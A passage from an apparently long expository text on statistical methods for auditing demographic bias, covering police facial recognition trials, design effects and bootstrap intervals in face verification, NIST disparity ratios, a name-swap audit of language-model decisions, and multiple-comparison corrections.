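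Comparing White participants with the Asian and Black participants combined gives 0.018. This result deserves less weight because the two groups were combined only after the counts had shown no false alerts among White participants. The three-group result doesn't have that problem, but it is still only moderate evidence because Mansfield also tested for differences by sex and age and at several thresholds.

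Mansfield describes Welch's test for the recognition rates but doesn't name a test for the false alerts, so the reason for his different conclusion is unclear. Either Welch's test or ANOVA on participants' individual rates could have missed the imbalance, because a participant with several false alerts would have widened the spread of those rates.

The imbalance by age is much stronger. All seven people were aged 21 to 30, an age group that made about 26% of the walks. If age made no difference, all seven would fall into the same one of the study's four age groups in only about one in 5,000 tests. Mansfield nonetheless concluded that false alerts at 0.60 were equitable by age, as well as by ethnicity and sex.

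Fussey objected that seven errors are too few to show that a system is unbiased. He was right, but the Met's position is weaker than he suggested, because these seven errors are some evidence of bias. The results at lower thresholds are further evidence. At a threshold of 0.56, 20% of Black participants had a false alert, compared with 2% of White participants, a gap with a pooled score of 5.2.

### What "not statistically significant" can support

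A non-significant result is evidence against a large gap only if the test had enough power to find one, so it should be reported with a power calculation or an interval for the gap. In the NEC test at a threshold of 0.62, only one person had a false alert, so no statistical test could have found a significant difference between ethnic groups, whatever that person's ethnicity.

A study in Essex shows how easily two small tests can seem to disagree. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's cameras, which used the same technology as NPL's Corsight test. Six people were misidentified, and four of them were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If exactly 47 of the actors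 were Black, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.035. NPL's result at threshold 55 was not significant, but two of the three people misidentified in its test were Black, so the two studies are compatible.

The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people who were on the watchlist. NPL had seen a similar pattern at threshold 55, with recognition rates of 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for White men, but its ANOVA across six groups was not significant (p = 0.15). The gap between those two groups is 3.1 standard errors, calculated from NPL's figures, which is slightly more than the 3.0 needed for significance after a correction for all 15 possible pairs. Essex Police paused its deployments because of the potential bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident about resuming.

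Under NPL's criterion for the Corsight test, a system is inequitable only if a difference between groups is both statistically significant and consequential for the people affected. The second condition is a sensible answer to the complaint about *Jones* that a large enough sample makes even a trivial gap significant. For false alerts, NPL took this condition from College of Policing guidance, which suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) in most operations. At threshold 50, for example, NPL expected a false alert rate for Black women of 0.27% with a watchlist of 18,000, which failed, and 0.027% with a watchlist of 1,800, which passed. It calculated these figures by assuming that false alerts fall in proportion to the size of the watchlist.

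The criterion is weak because a system passes if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, even when the test was too small to detect an important difference. A safer version would require the upper confidence limit for each group's false alert rate to be below 1 in 1,000.

At threshold 55, one of 60 Black women had false alerts, and the Wilson interval for that share extends to 8.9%. In the worst case, 8.9% of Black women would set off a false alert on every walk, and the false alert rate would be 8.9% with the test's watchlist of 180,000. By NPL's scaling, the rate would be 0.89% with a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.09% with one of 1,800. NPL called the system equitable at this threshold for both of these smaller watchlists. Its conclusion still holds in the worst case for the watchlist of 1,800, but for the watchlist of 18,000 the rate could be almost nine times the recommended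 maximum.

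## Face verification: when the same people are counted many times

The police tests produced too few errors to support firm conclusions. In tests of face verification, by contrast, even a small collection of photographs yields an enormous number of comparisons. But these comparisons reuse the same people, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

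Face verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. As in the police systems, the software declares a match if its similarity score reaches a threshold. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, call two photographs of one person a genuine pair and photographs of two different people an impostor pair. False non-matches are errors on genuine pairs, and false matches are errors on impostor pairs.

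Suppose an auditor has five photographs of each of 600 people. The 3,000 photographs form 3,000 × 2,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 4.5 million. Only 6,000 of these pairs are genuine, ten for each person. Each person also appears in 14,975 impostor pairs, so one face that is easily mistaken for others can produce thousands of false matches.

### The design effect

The usual standard error assumes that the cases are independent, but several cases from one person usually aren't. If the software rejects a genuine pair because someone has grown a beard, it will probably reject that person's other pairs for the same reason, and the later errors add little information.

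Suppose each person contributes $m$ cases, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of $r$. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single case, which is $p(1-p)$. The variance of one person's number of errors is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

If the cases were independent, the variance would be only $m\sigma^2$. The usual formula therefore understates the variance by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect and divides the N-sigma score by the same factor.

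For example, 4,000 cases from 400 people, ten each, with a correlation of 0.3, have a design effect of $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. Dividing 4,000 by 3.7 gives an effective sample size of about 1,080, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If the usual formula gives a score of 4.0 and the design effect is the same in both groups, the corrected score is $4.0/\sqrt{3.7}$, or about 2.1. If the true error rates are equal, the probability of observing a gap at least this large rises from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 27. An auditor who ignored the correlation would find a "significant" gap in 31% of tests of equally accurate groups, instead of 5%.

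Photographing the same people more often helps very little. With 100 cases each instead of ten, the 400 people would provide 40,000 cases, but the effective sample size would rise only from 1,080 to 1,300. One person's cases together count as at most $1/r$ independent cases, or 3.3 here. Recruiting another 400 people with ten cases each would double the effective sample size.

The design effect can also settle the objection that the court declined to consider in *Jones*, where the Boston police had tested many of the same officers' hair every year. Even if every officer had taken all eight annual tests and always got the same result, which would make the design effect 8, the score would have fallen from 7.14 to 2.5, still above the courts' threshold of 1.96.

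All of this concerns repetition within a group. When the same cases appear in both groups, as in a matched design, the repetition can reduce the standard error of the gap.

### False non-matches in mugshots

*Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups* (Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2022) uses a bootstrap to find which groups' rates differ from the rest. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to people classified by race, sex and age at once, and tries it on the mugshot collection MORPH-II. The false non-match rate was 2.4% in 41,964 comparisons of Black people and 5.3% in 9,885 comparisons of white people. By the usual pooled formula, that gap is 15.3 standard errors.

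The comparisons came from 10,561 Black people and 2,599 white people, with about four comparisons per person. If each person's comparisons had all given the same result, each person would count as a single case and the score would be 7.8. The design effect could be larger than this calculation implies, because some people have more photographs than others. Someone with ten mugshots contributes 45 pairs and someone with two contributes one, so a few frequently arrested people can largely determine the error rate.

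Resampling people instead of comparisons deals with both problems. Schuckers and colleagues drew people at random with replacement and kept all of each person's comparisons together. For each resample, they recorded the largest change in any category's error rate from its original value, across two races, two sexes and three age groups. This change was below 0.94 percentage points in 97.5% of resamples. They therefore flagged any category whose error rate was more than 0.94 points from the overall rate of 2.96%. The flagged categories were white people and women (5.7%).

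They call the result a 95% interval, but it is wider than that, because the movements are measured without sign and their 97.5th percentile already covers both directions. Using the 95th percentile, 0.82 points, flags the same two categories. A single margin for all categories is also too wide for the largest ones. It did not flag Black people, even though the data has only two racial groups, so one group's rate can differ from the overall rate only if the other's does too.

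Their simulations are a useful check on the design effect. In one, 400 people in three categories made ten attempts each, with a true false non-match rate of 2.5% and a correlation of 0.2. The 95th percentile of the largest movement was 1.8 percentage points on average. The normal approximation gives 1.7 points with the design effect of 2.8, but only 1.0 without it.

For false non-matches, an auditor can also calculate each person's error rate and use the spread of those rates to get the standard error, as the National Physical Laboratory did in its police tests. This method is not quite enough for false alerts, because the participants in those tests shared a watchlist. One face on the watchlist could set off alerts for several participants, which would make their results correlated.

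### Why false matches need a different formula

Each false match involves two people. The comparison of Ana with Ben belongs with Ana's other comparisons and also with Ben's, so an auditor can't sort impostor pairs into separate clusters, one for each person.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a variance formula for this situation. Suppose $G$ people have the same number of photographs each. They form $N = G(G-1)/2$ pairs of people, and each pair has its own false match rate. Write $V$ for the variance of that rate, and $C$ for the covariance between two pairs that share one person. Each pair shares a person with $2(G-2)$ others: Ana with Ben overlaps with Ana's $G-2$ other pairs and with Ben's. The variance of the overall false match rate is therefore

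$$\frac{V + 2(G-2)C}{N} = \frac{2V}{G(G-1)} + \frac{4(G-2)\,C}{G(G-1)}.$$

The first term would be the variance if all the pairs were independent. Dividing the whole expression by that term gives a design effect of $1 + 2(G-2)\,C/V$, which grows with the number of people. The table assumes one photograph per person and a correlation, $C/V$, of only 0.01.

| People | Comparisons | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage of a naive 95% interval |
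|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 2.0 | 625 | 84% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.0 | 1,700 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 21 | 24,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 201 | 250,000 | 11% |

Coverage is how often an interval contains the true rate. It falls from row to row because the naive interval narrows as the number of comparisons grows, while in large tests the real uncertainty shrinks only as the number of people grows. A naive score of 10 from the test with 1,000 people would fall to about 2.2 with the correct standard error.

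An auditor could avoid dependence between comparisons by using each person in only one. But 1,000 people would then provide only 500 comparisons, while all their possible comparisons are as informative as 24,000 independent ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest non-overlapping pairs only for very large collections, where computing every comparison is impractical.

To score the gap between two groups, the auditor applies the variance formula to each group and combines the results as for any other gap. This works if both people in every impostor pair belong to the same group. If some pairs mix the groups, some people count toward both error rates, and the auditor also needs the covariance between the two rates.

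### Six kinds of interval

Fogliato and colleagues compared six ways of making a confidence interval for these error rates. Two are versions of the Wilson interval. The naive version uses the number of comparisons as the sample size. The adjusted version estimates $V$ and $C$ from the data, calculates the variance, and uses the number of independent comparisons that would have the same variance:

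$$n^* = \frac{\widehat{FMR}\,(1-\widehat{FMR})}{\widehat{\text{Var}}(\widehat{FMR})}.$$

They never let $n^*$ fall below $G/2$, the number of pairs that can be formed without using anyone twice.

The other four are bootstraps. Resampling the comparisons one at a time would repeat the naive error, because it treats Ana's comparisons as unrelated to each other. The resampled rates would then vary by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, exactly as in the formula for independent cases. All four methods therefore start by resampling people:

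- The subsets bootstrap draws $G$ people with replacement and includes every comparison between each person drawn and everyone in the original data.
- The two-level bootstrap does the same, then resamples the comparisons within each drawn person's set.
- The vertex bootstrap draws people in the same way but uses only the comparisons among the people drawn. If someone is drawn twice, the average false match rate stands in for the comparison of that person with their own copy.
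- The double-or-nothing bootstrap gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 at random and multiplies the weights of the two people in each comparison.

The subsets bootstrap works for false non-matches, which involve one person, but it resamples only one of the two people in a false match. Suppose a resample contains Ana twice and Ben once. Their comparison should count twice, as it does in the vertex bootstrap, but the subsets bootstrap in effect averages their weights and counts it one and a half times. Each person's influence on the result therefore varies only half as much as it should, and in a large test the standard error is half the correct size. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true rate only about 67% of the time, and an N-sigma score based on that standard error is twice as large as it should be.

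The vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps, by contrast, overestimate the variance in small tests. The formulas of Fogliato and colleagues imply that both count the first term of the variance, the one with $V$, about three times. The excess matters little when there are many people and the shared-person term dominates, but it makes the intervals too wide when that term is small.

### What the simulations found

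Fogliato and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data, because measuring coverage requires knowing the true error rate. Each artificial photograph was a list of 128 numbers, made up of a part specific to the person and random noise. Fifty people with five photographs each gave 500 genuine pairs and 30,625 impostor pairs. They repeated the simulation up to 1,000 times and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

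| Interval | Coverage, false match rate of 1% | Coverage, false match rate of 0.1% | Coverage, false non-match rates of 1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Adjusted Wilson | Close to 95% | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |
| Subsets bootstrap | Too low | Too low | Close to 95% |
| Two-level bootstrap | Too low | Too low | Slightly too high |
| Vertex bootstrap | Close to 95% | Too high | Close to 95% |
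| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Close to 95% | Too high | Close to 95% |

In one example, two algorithms had the same underlying false match rate of 10%. The naive, subsets and two-level intervals were so narrow that an auditor could have concluded that one algorithm was worse. The same mistake could make a system that is equally accurate across demographic groups look biased against one of them. The naive interval's coverage fell as the number of people grew.

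The bootstraps fail when errors are very rare. If the true false non-match rate is 0.1%, a test with 500 genuine pairs will contain 0.5 errors on average. Even with independent comparisons, 61% of such tests would contain no errors, and correlation makes this more common because the errors concentrate in fewer people. The bootstrap interval for an error-free test contains only zero, so it misses the true rate. None of the bootstraps, even those that account for shared people, can therefore have coverage above 39%.

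The adjusted Wilson interval avoids this failure, but it can be very wide. If 30,625 comparisons among 50 people produce no false matches, the data provide no estimate of the variance, so the auditor has to use the minimum sample size of 25. The interval runs from 0% to 13%, compared with 0% to 0.013% for the naive version. Treating 30,625 comparisons as 25 is too pessimistic, but the auditor can't tell from the data by how much.

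Results on real photographs were less clear. Fogliato and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 people from a commercial version of MORPH with about 400,000 mugshots of 65,000 people. The adjusted Wilson interval again did better than the bootstraps when errors were rarest, but at a false non-match rate of 1%, every method's coverage was too low. One possible reason is that mugshots taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, which would make errors correlated between people as well. None of the six methods allows for that. Another possible reason is that the "true" rates were themselves estimates.

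They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval in general, with the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps as alternatives when errors are common enough. They strongly advise against the other three methods. The case against the naive interval is the clearest, because its coverage gets worse with more data. The subsets bootstrap is still adequate for false non-matches if the test has plenty of errors.

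As a rule of thumb for planning a test with $G$ people and ten photographs of each, they give the half-width of an interval for the false non-match rate (FNMR) as about $\sqrt{FNMR/(10G)}$. If the rate is 0.01% and the test has 1,000 people, the half-width is 0.01 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. They found little benefit in collecting more than 10 to 15 photographs per person.

### How NIST reports demographic differences

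NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* page, which presents results from the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, expresses demographic differences as ratios and measures of spread, not as numbers of standard errors. NIST last updated the page's main table in March 2025.

For false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. It then compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes 50 groups. The table gives the best and worst groups' rates and several measures of how much the rates differ. These include three ratios (the worst rate divided by the best rate, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean), the Gini coefficient (the average difference between groups, divided by the mean) and the groups' average distance from the geometric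 mean on a logarithmic scale. Separate columns compare women with men, older with younger adults, and three regions with Eastern Europe. For false non-matches, NIST compares regions of birth, using photographs from airport immigration desks.

The worst rate divided by the geometric mean was the leading candidate for a summary measure in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. ISO/IEC (2024) included this ratio and the Gini coefficient in an international standard.

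Which system ranks as more biased can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose two systems are each tested on four demographic groups. In system A, one group has a false match rate of 10 per 100,000 and the other three have a rate of 1 per 100,000. In system B, three groups have the higher rate and one has the lower.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 10 | 10 |
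| Worst rate ÷ arithmetic mean | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | 5.6 | 1.8 |

Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024), in *Sum of Group Error Differences*, criticise the first kind of ratio for ignoring every group between the best and the worst. Dividing by a mean includes those groups, but it makes system B look fairer even though three of its groups face the higher risk instead of one. The Gini coefficient also favours B. A single summary is therefore a poor substitute for the list of group error rates.

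Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. If one group has no errors, the geometric mean of the rates is zero and the ratio is undefined. An inaccurate system can also get a better ratio than an accurate one. Howard (2022), in slides on the draft of the international standard, gives the extreme example of a system with a false match rate of 100% for both groups, which a comparison of the rates would classify as very fair. Howard proposes considering accuracy and fairness together, and keeping only the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both. This reduced 127 algorithms in NIST's results to nine.

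Large differences persist in current software. In *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, Grother (2026) shows one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. Comparisons of two different men produced a false match about once in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, a ratio of about 15. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm.

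Whether such a ratio matters depends on how an organisation uses the software. A database search compares one face with many others, so the chance of a false match is roughly the false match rate times the number of people in the database. Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. If false matches occur only within groups, a thousand searches from each group would produce about 200 false matches for the first and 8 for the second.

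### Why a significance score adds little here

NIST's samples are so large that the number of standard errors mostly reflects sample size. If NIST had measured the Polish and Ghanaian rates on a million independent comparisons each, the gap would be 23 standard errors. Having the same people in many comparisons would lower that number, perhaps by a lot, but the ratio of the two rates, 15, is still what describes the risk.

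NIST used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people in its 2019 study. If two groups of 500,000 people each had false non-match rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, with one comparison per person, the gap would be 4.9 standard errors. The score would need no correction for clustering because each person would be counted only once. It would be sound evidence of a difference between the groups, and that difference would be one false non-match per 1,000 people.

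Low scores are more informative at this scale, because a large test would probably have detected any gap large enough to matter. In a March 2026 report on iris recognition, NIST used sex, race and eye colour to predict which searches would miss the right person. Across 311,452 observations, these characteristics improved the model's fit by only about 0.004%. Even if all the observations are independent, that improvement is statistically significant only if the system missed more than about 14% of the people it should have found.

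## An audit of language-model agents: the largest gap among six groups

When an audit has little data and several groups, the widest gap between any two groups can look large even if the system treats every group alike. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) test whether language models treat people differently according to their names. They report that they mistook such a gap for bias in an early draft, and the correction became a main result of the study.

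Morla and colleagues created 48 short profiles of invented people: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The profiles mention no age, sex or location. The researchers added a name that suggests a race and a sex, such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington or Jose Rodriguez. They gave each profile six names in turn, one each for Black, Hispanic and white women and men, and sent each version to a model in a separate call. The model returns a yes-or-no decision (interview the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the patient) and a score, which runs from 0 to 100 for job applicants.

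The prompt comes in five forms. One asks the model to decide at once, another to reason first, a third to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and a fourth to decide with the option of asking for more information. The fifth is a control that adds text without asking for reasoning. Each form is a single call, and nothing happens when the model asks for information, so these agents do little more than answer a question.

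The first version of the study, from June 2026, tested only Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with 12 profiles for each task. The revised version covers 7,909 decisions, with data up to August. It doubles the number of job applicants and also tests Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on all three tasks. It tests two more Anthropic models, Sonnet and Fable, on part of the hiring task.

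The audit has no error rates because nobody has established the right decisions. Morla and colleagues labelled each profile as a clear yes, a clear no or borderline, but the practitioners who reviewed them, one per task, agreed with only 40 of the 48 labels. The clinician objected that triage ranks patients instead of turning them away. A gap in this audit is therefore a difference in approval rates or scores, as in the American hiring cases. The design does avoid one difficulty of the COMPAS dispute, because the same profiles appear in every group and so the groups can't differ in underlying risk.

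### The range of six values

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. When Morla and colleagues repeated identical calls, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its score about two thirds of the time. Six names would therefore produce a range of scores even if names had no effect. To allow for this, the early draft averaged the difference between each profile's highest and lowest of six scores, then divided that average by the average difference between two identical calls. The result was about 2.4, which looked like bias well above the noise.

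But six random values usually spread further than two. Suppose that $k$ independent, normally distributed estimates have the same true value and the same standard error $\sigma$. The expected difference between the highest and the lowest is

$$E[R_k] = \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-\Phi(x)^k-(1-\Phi(x))^k\right]dx,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $x$. The expression in square brackets is the probability that $x$ falls between the lowest and highest values, and adding it up over every $x$ gives the average distance between them. This comes to 1.13 standard errors for two estimates and 2.53 for six. A model that ignored names would therefore have a ratio of about 2.25, so 2.4 is hardly evidence of bias.

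The number of groups affects N-sigma scores in the same way. The table assumes equally precise estimates and equal true rates.

| Groups | Pairs | Expected spread, in standard errors of one estimate | Chance that the largest score exceeds 1.96 | 5% cut-off for the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 12% | 2.34 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 37% | 2.85 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.1 | 63% | 3.16 |
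| 20 | 190 | 3.7 | 92% | 3.54 |

The cut-offs come from the studentized range distribution, which describes the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. For six groups, that gap exceeds 4.03 standard errors of one estimate 5% of the time. The standard error of a gap between two estimates is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one estimate, so the cut-off for the score is $4.03/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.85. *Studentized Range Distribution (3 of 3)*, a page from an online statistics textbook, gives this factor as 1.414.

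Comparing all pairs with this cut-off is known as Tukey's test. According to *All Pairwise Comparisons among Means*, from the same textbook, it keeps the overall rate of false alarms at the chosen level but has less power than other methods. For example, a real gap that would exceed 1.96 in 80% of tests would exceed 2.85 in only about 48%. The Bonferroni correction is slightly stricter, with a cut-off of 2.94 for 15 pairs. An auditor who chooses one reference group in advance has only five gaps to test, which lowers the Bonferroni cut-off to 2.58.

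Morla and colleagues compare the spread of six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce among six scores, rather than using the 2.85 cut-off. For job applicants and the simplest prompt, the June test found an average spread of 7.8 points, which is 1.8 times the difference between two identical calls. Noise alone would have produced a spread of about 9.2 points, so the corrected ratio is 0.85. Across nine combinations of task and prompt, the average ratio fell from 2.4 to 0.83 and no corrected ratio was above 1, so the apparent bias had disappeared.

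Those ratios may be a little too low. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise by pooling the unexplained variation across all the profiles in a task. If the model's outputs vary little on easy profiles but a lot on borderline ones, pooling overstates the spread for a typical profile. The revised study uses repeated calls to measure the noise instead.

Yes-or-no decisions need a similar correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 8% of its decisions when asked again. If all its decisions were equally unstable, six calls would disagree on about 23% of profiles. The first version repeated the original mistake by comparing the 8% figure with the share of profiles where any of the six names received a different decision. The revised version relies mainly on comparisons between two names.

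### What matching does to the standard error

Using the same profiles for every group also makes the standard error of a gap much smaller. Applicants' scores differ mostly because some applicants are better qualified, and that variation cancels out when an auditor compares two versions of one profile. Write $d_i$ for profile $i$'s score under one name minus its score under another. The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

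$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_1^2+s_2^2-2r s_1 s_2,$$

where $n$ is the number of profiles, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the scores under the two names, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores.

For example, suppose that 24 applicants' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each call adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the gap is 2 points. The formula for separate samples gives a standard error of 5.8 points, so the gap is 0.3 standard errors. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.87 points, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors. That exceeds the threshold of 1.96 for a single gap, but not the threshold of 2.85 for the largest of 15 gaps.

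McNemar's test does the same for yes-or-no decisions. It uses only the profiles whose decision changes with the name. If $b$ profiles get a yes only under the first name and $c$ only under the second, the gap in approval rates is $(b-c)/n$ and the score is

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If the names make no difference, each changed decision is equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails in $b+c$ tosses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$.

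Suppose a model approves 520 of 1,000 profiles under one name and 500 of the same profiles under another. Treating these as separate samples gives a score of 0.9. But if 35 profiles were approved only under the first name and 15 only under the second, McNemar's score is $20/\sqrt{50}$, or 2.8. An auditor has to keep the paired results to calculate McNemar's score, because the approval rates alone aren't enough.

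When few decisions change, the auditor should use exact coin-toss probabilities. Five changes in the same direction have a two-sided probability of 6.3%, and six have a probability of 3.1%. The June test had only 12 profiles per task, so a gap could reach significance only if a name changed at least half of the decisions, all in the same direction. Morla and colleagues ran 120 comparisons of decisions and scores between pairs of names and found no significant gap after correction, but with so few profiles this is very weak evidence that names did not affect decisions.

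### A small but consistent difference

In the revised study, Morla and colleagues also use a randomization test, which extends the paired comparison to all six names. If names make no difference, any of a profile's six scores could equally have gone with any of its names. The test shuffles the names within each profile many times and checks how often the shuffled data show differences between groups as large as the real ones. The differences must be measured by a quantity that depends on which group got which score, such as the differences between the groups' average scores. A profile's highest score minus its lowest would not work, because shuffling the names leaves it unchanged.

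The corrected spread and the randomization test flagged different cases among 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. In two combinations, both with Llama, the six scores were spread more widely than noise would explain, but no group scored consistently higher or lower. Morla and colleagues put little weight on these two results because the noise estimates were unstable. In four others, all in hiring, the randomization test was significant after a correction for the number of tests, although the spread was no wider than expected from noise. Names for white men had the lowest average score in all four.

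These results are compatible because averaging makes small, consistent differences easier to see. Suppose again that call-to-call noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of the six scores for one profile will differ by about 7.6 points. If the auditor averages each group over 24 profiles with two calls each, the highest and lowest averages will differ by about 1.1 points. A consistent shift of 2 points would barely widen the gap for one profile but would stand out in the averages.

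In the four significant results, the highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the hundred-point scale. There are good reasons to doubt that names for white men would come last in another test. None of the four results was significant with the original 12 profiles, none involved Claude Haiku 4.5, and significant gaps in small tests tend to be overestimates. The names also convey more than race and sex. Ten volunteers rated Black-sounding names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and Hispanic-sounding names as foreign-born in 95%. They found white men's names slightly harder to pronounce than most of the others, which could itself lower their scores.

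The nonsignificant results don't establish equal treatment either. Morla and colleagues calculate that the hiring test had a 98% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.8, but only a 66% chance of detecting one of 0.5. For loans and triage, the corresponding chances were 92% and 48%. They recommend 36 profiles with three calls for each version, which would detect an effect size of 0.5 about 97% of the time.

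### Splitting people into many groups

An auditor who combines race, sex and age can end up with dozens of small groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* shows that this can make a model look less fair than it is. Its simulations divide 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and calculate six summary measures of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups and the variance across groups. All six are too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of groups.

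Suppose a model is 90% accurate for every group. The best and worst observed accuracies will differ by about 2 percentage points among five groups of 1,000 people, and by about 21 points among 100 groups of 50. An auditor could conclude that the model discriminates more by language than by age only because the data contain more languages than age groups.

The variance is the easiest measure to correct. On average, the observed variance across groups equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. Subtracting an estimate of the second part gives

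$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}SE_k^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $p_k$ is a group's observed rate and $\bar p$ is the average of those rates. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero.

A bootstrap interval around this estimate requires a second correction, because each resample adds about as much chance variation as the original data already contain. The "double-corrected" estimate therefore subtracts roughly twice the average squared standard error from the variance in each resample. The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for 100 groups averaging 50 people each.

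| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% in every group | 10 to 90 people | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 people | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction changed a conclusion about a model that predicted income from the Adult data set, a widely used extract of US census records. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates across racial groups and across age groups excluded zero, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The uncorrected result was weak evidence. A variance can't be negative, so its uncorrected interval nearly always excludes zero, as does the interval for a gap measured without regard to direction.

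### A test that adapts to group size

A corrected variance summarises all the groups together, but an auditor may want to test each one separately. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares the rate of favourable decisions in each group with the rate for everyone else. The method counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which is the same as the unpooled N-sigma score.

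If any count is below 30, it switches to a Bayesian test:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts. This represents a starting assumption that every possible rate is equally likely.
2. Draw many plausible pairs of rates, one for the group and one for everyone else, from the probability distribution that these counts imply.
3. Subtract one rate from the other in each pair.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval, and report a gap if it excludes zero.

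Ferrara and colleagues compared the two intervals on the Adult data, where a favourable decision is a prediction of high income.

| Group | People | Wald interval, in points | Bayesian interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
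| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The first Wald interval is far too narrow for a group of two people. The model predicted a low income for both, and the Wald formula assigns no uncertainty to a rate of 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval for the same reason. For the two larger groups, the Wald and Bayesian intervals nearly agree.

The method also shows which groups are too small to test. If a classifier gives an unfavourable decision to half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine such decisions to show a significant disadvantage. If it gives them to 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant disadvantage, even if every member gets an unfavourable decision.

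Ferrara and colleagues tried their size-adaptive test on 20 random splits of the Adult data and of the COMPAS defendants' records, training a new classifier each time. They compared it with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points. For one small group of COMPAS defendants, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits but was never significant under the size-adaptive test. In one large group in the Adult data, the test detected a gap below the limit. Using the Wald test for nearly every group in the Adult data would have produced 1,159 significant results across all the splits, compared with 1,097 for the size-adaptive test.

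The test clearly improves on the Wald formula for small groups, but Ferrara and colleagues go too far when they define a fairness violation as a statistically significant gap, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Their procedure also tests every group at the 5% level, regardless of how many there are. Grouping the COMPAS data by race, age, sex and every combination of these gives 81 non-empty groups. Even if a classifier treated them all alike, the procedure would flag about four on average.

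### Choosing a correction

Suppose an auditor compares ten separate groups with a fixed benchmark. Six of the scores are 3.5, 2.9, 2.75, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.0, and the other four are below 1.5. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the threshold is 1.96, and six groups exceed it. If all ten true rates matched the benchmark, the chance of at least one false alarm at that threshold would be 40%.

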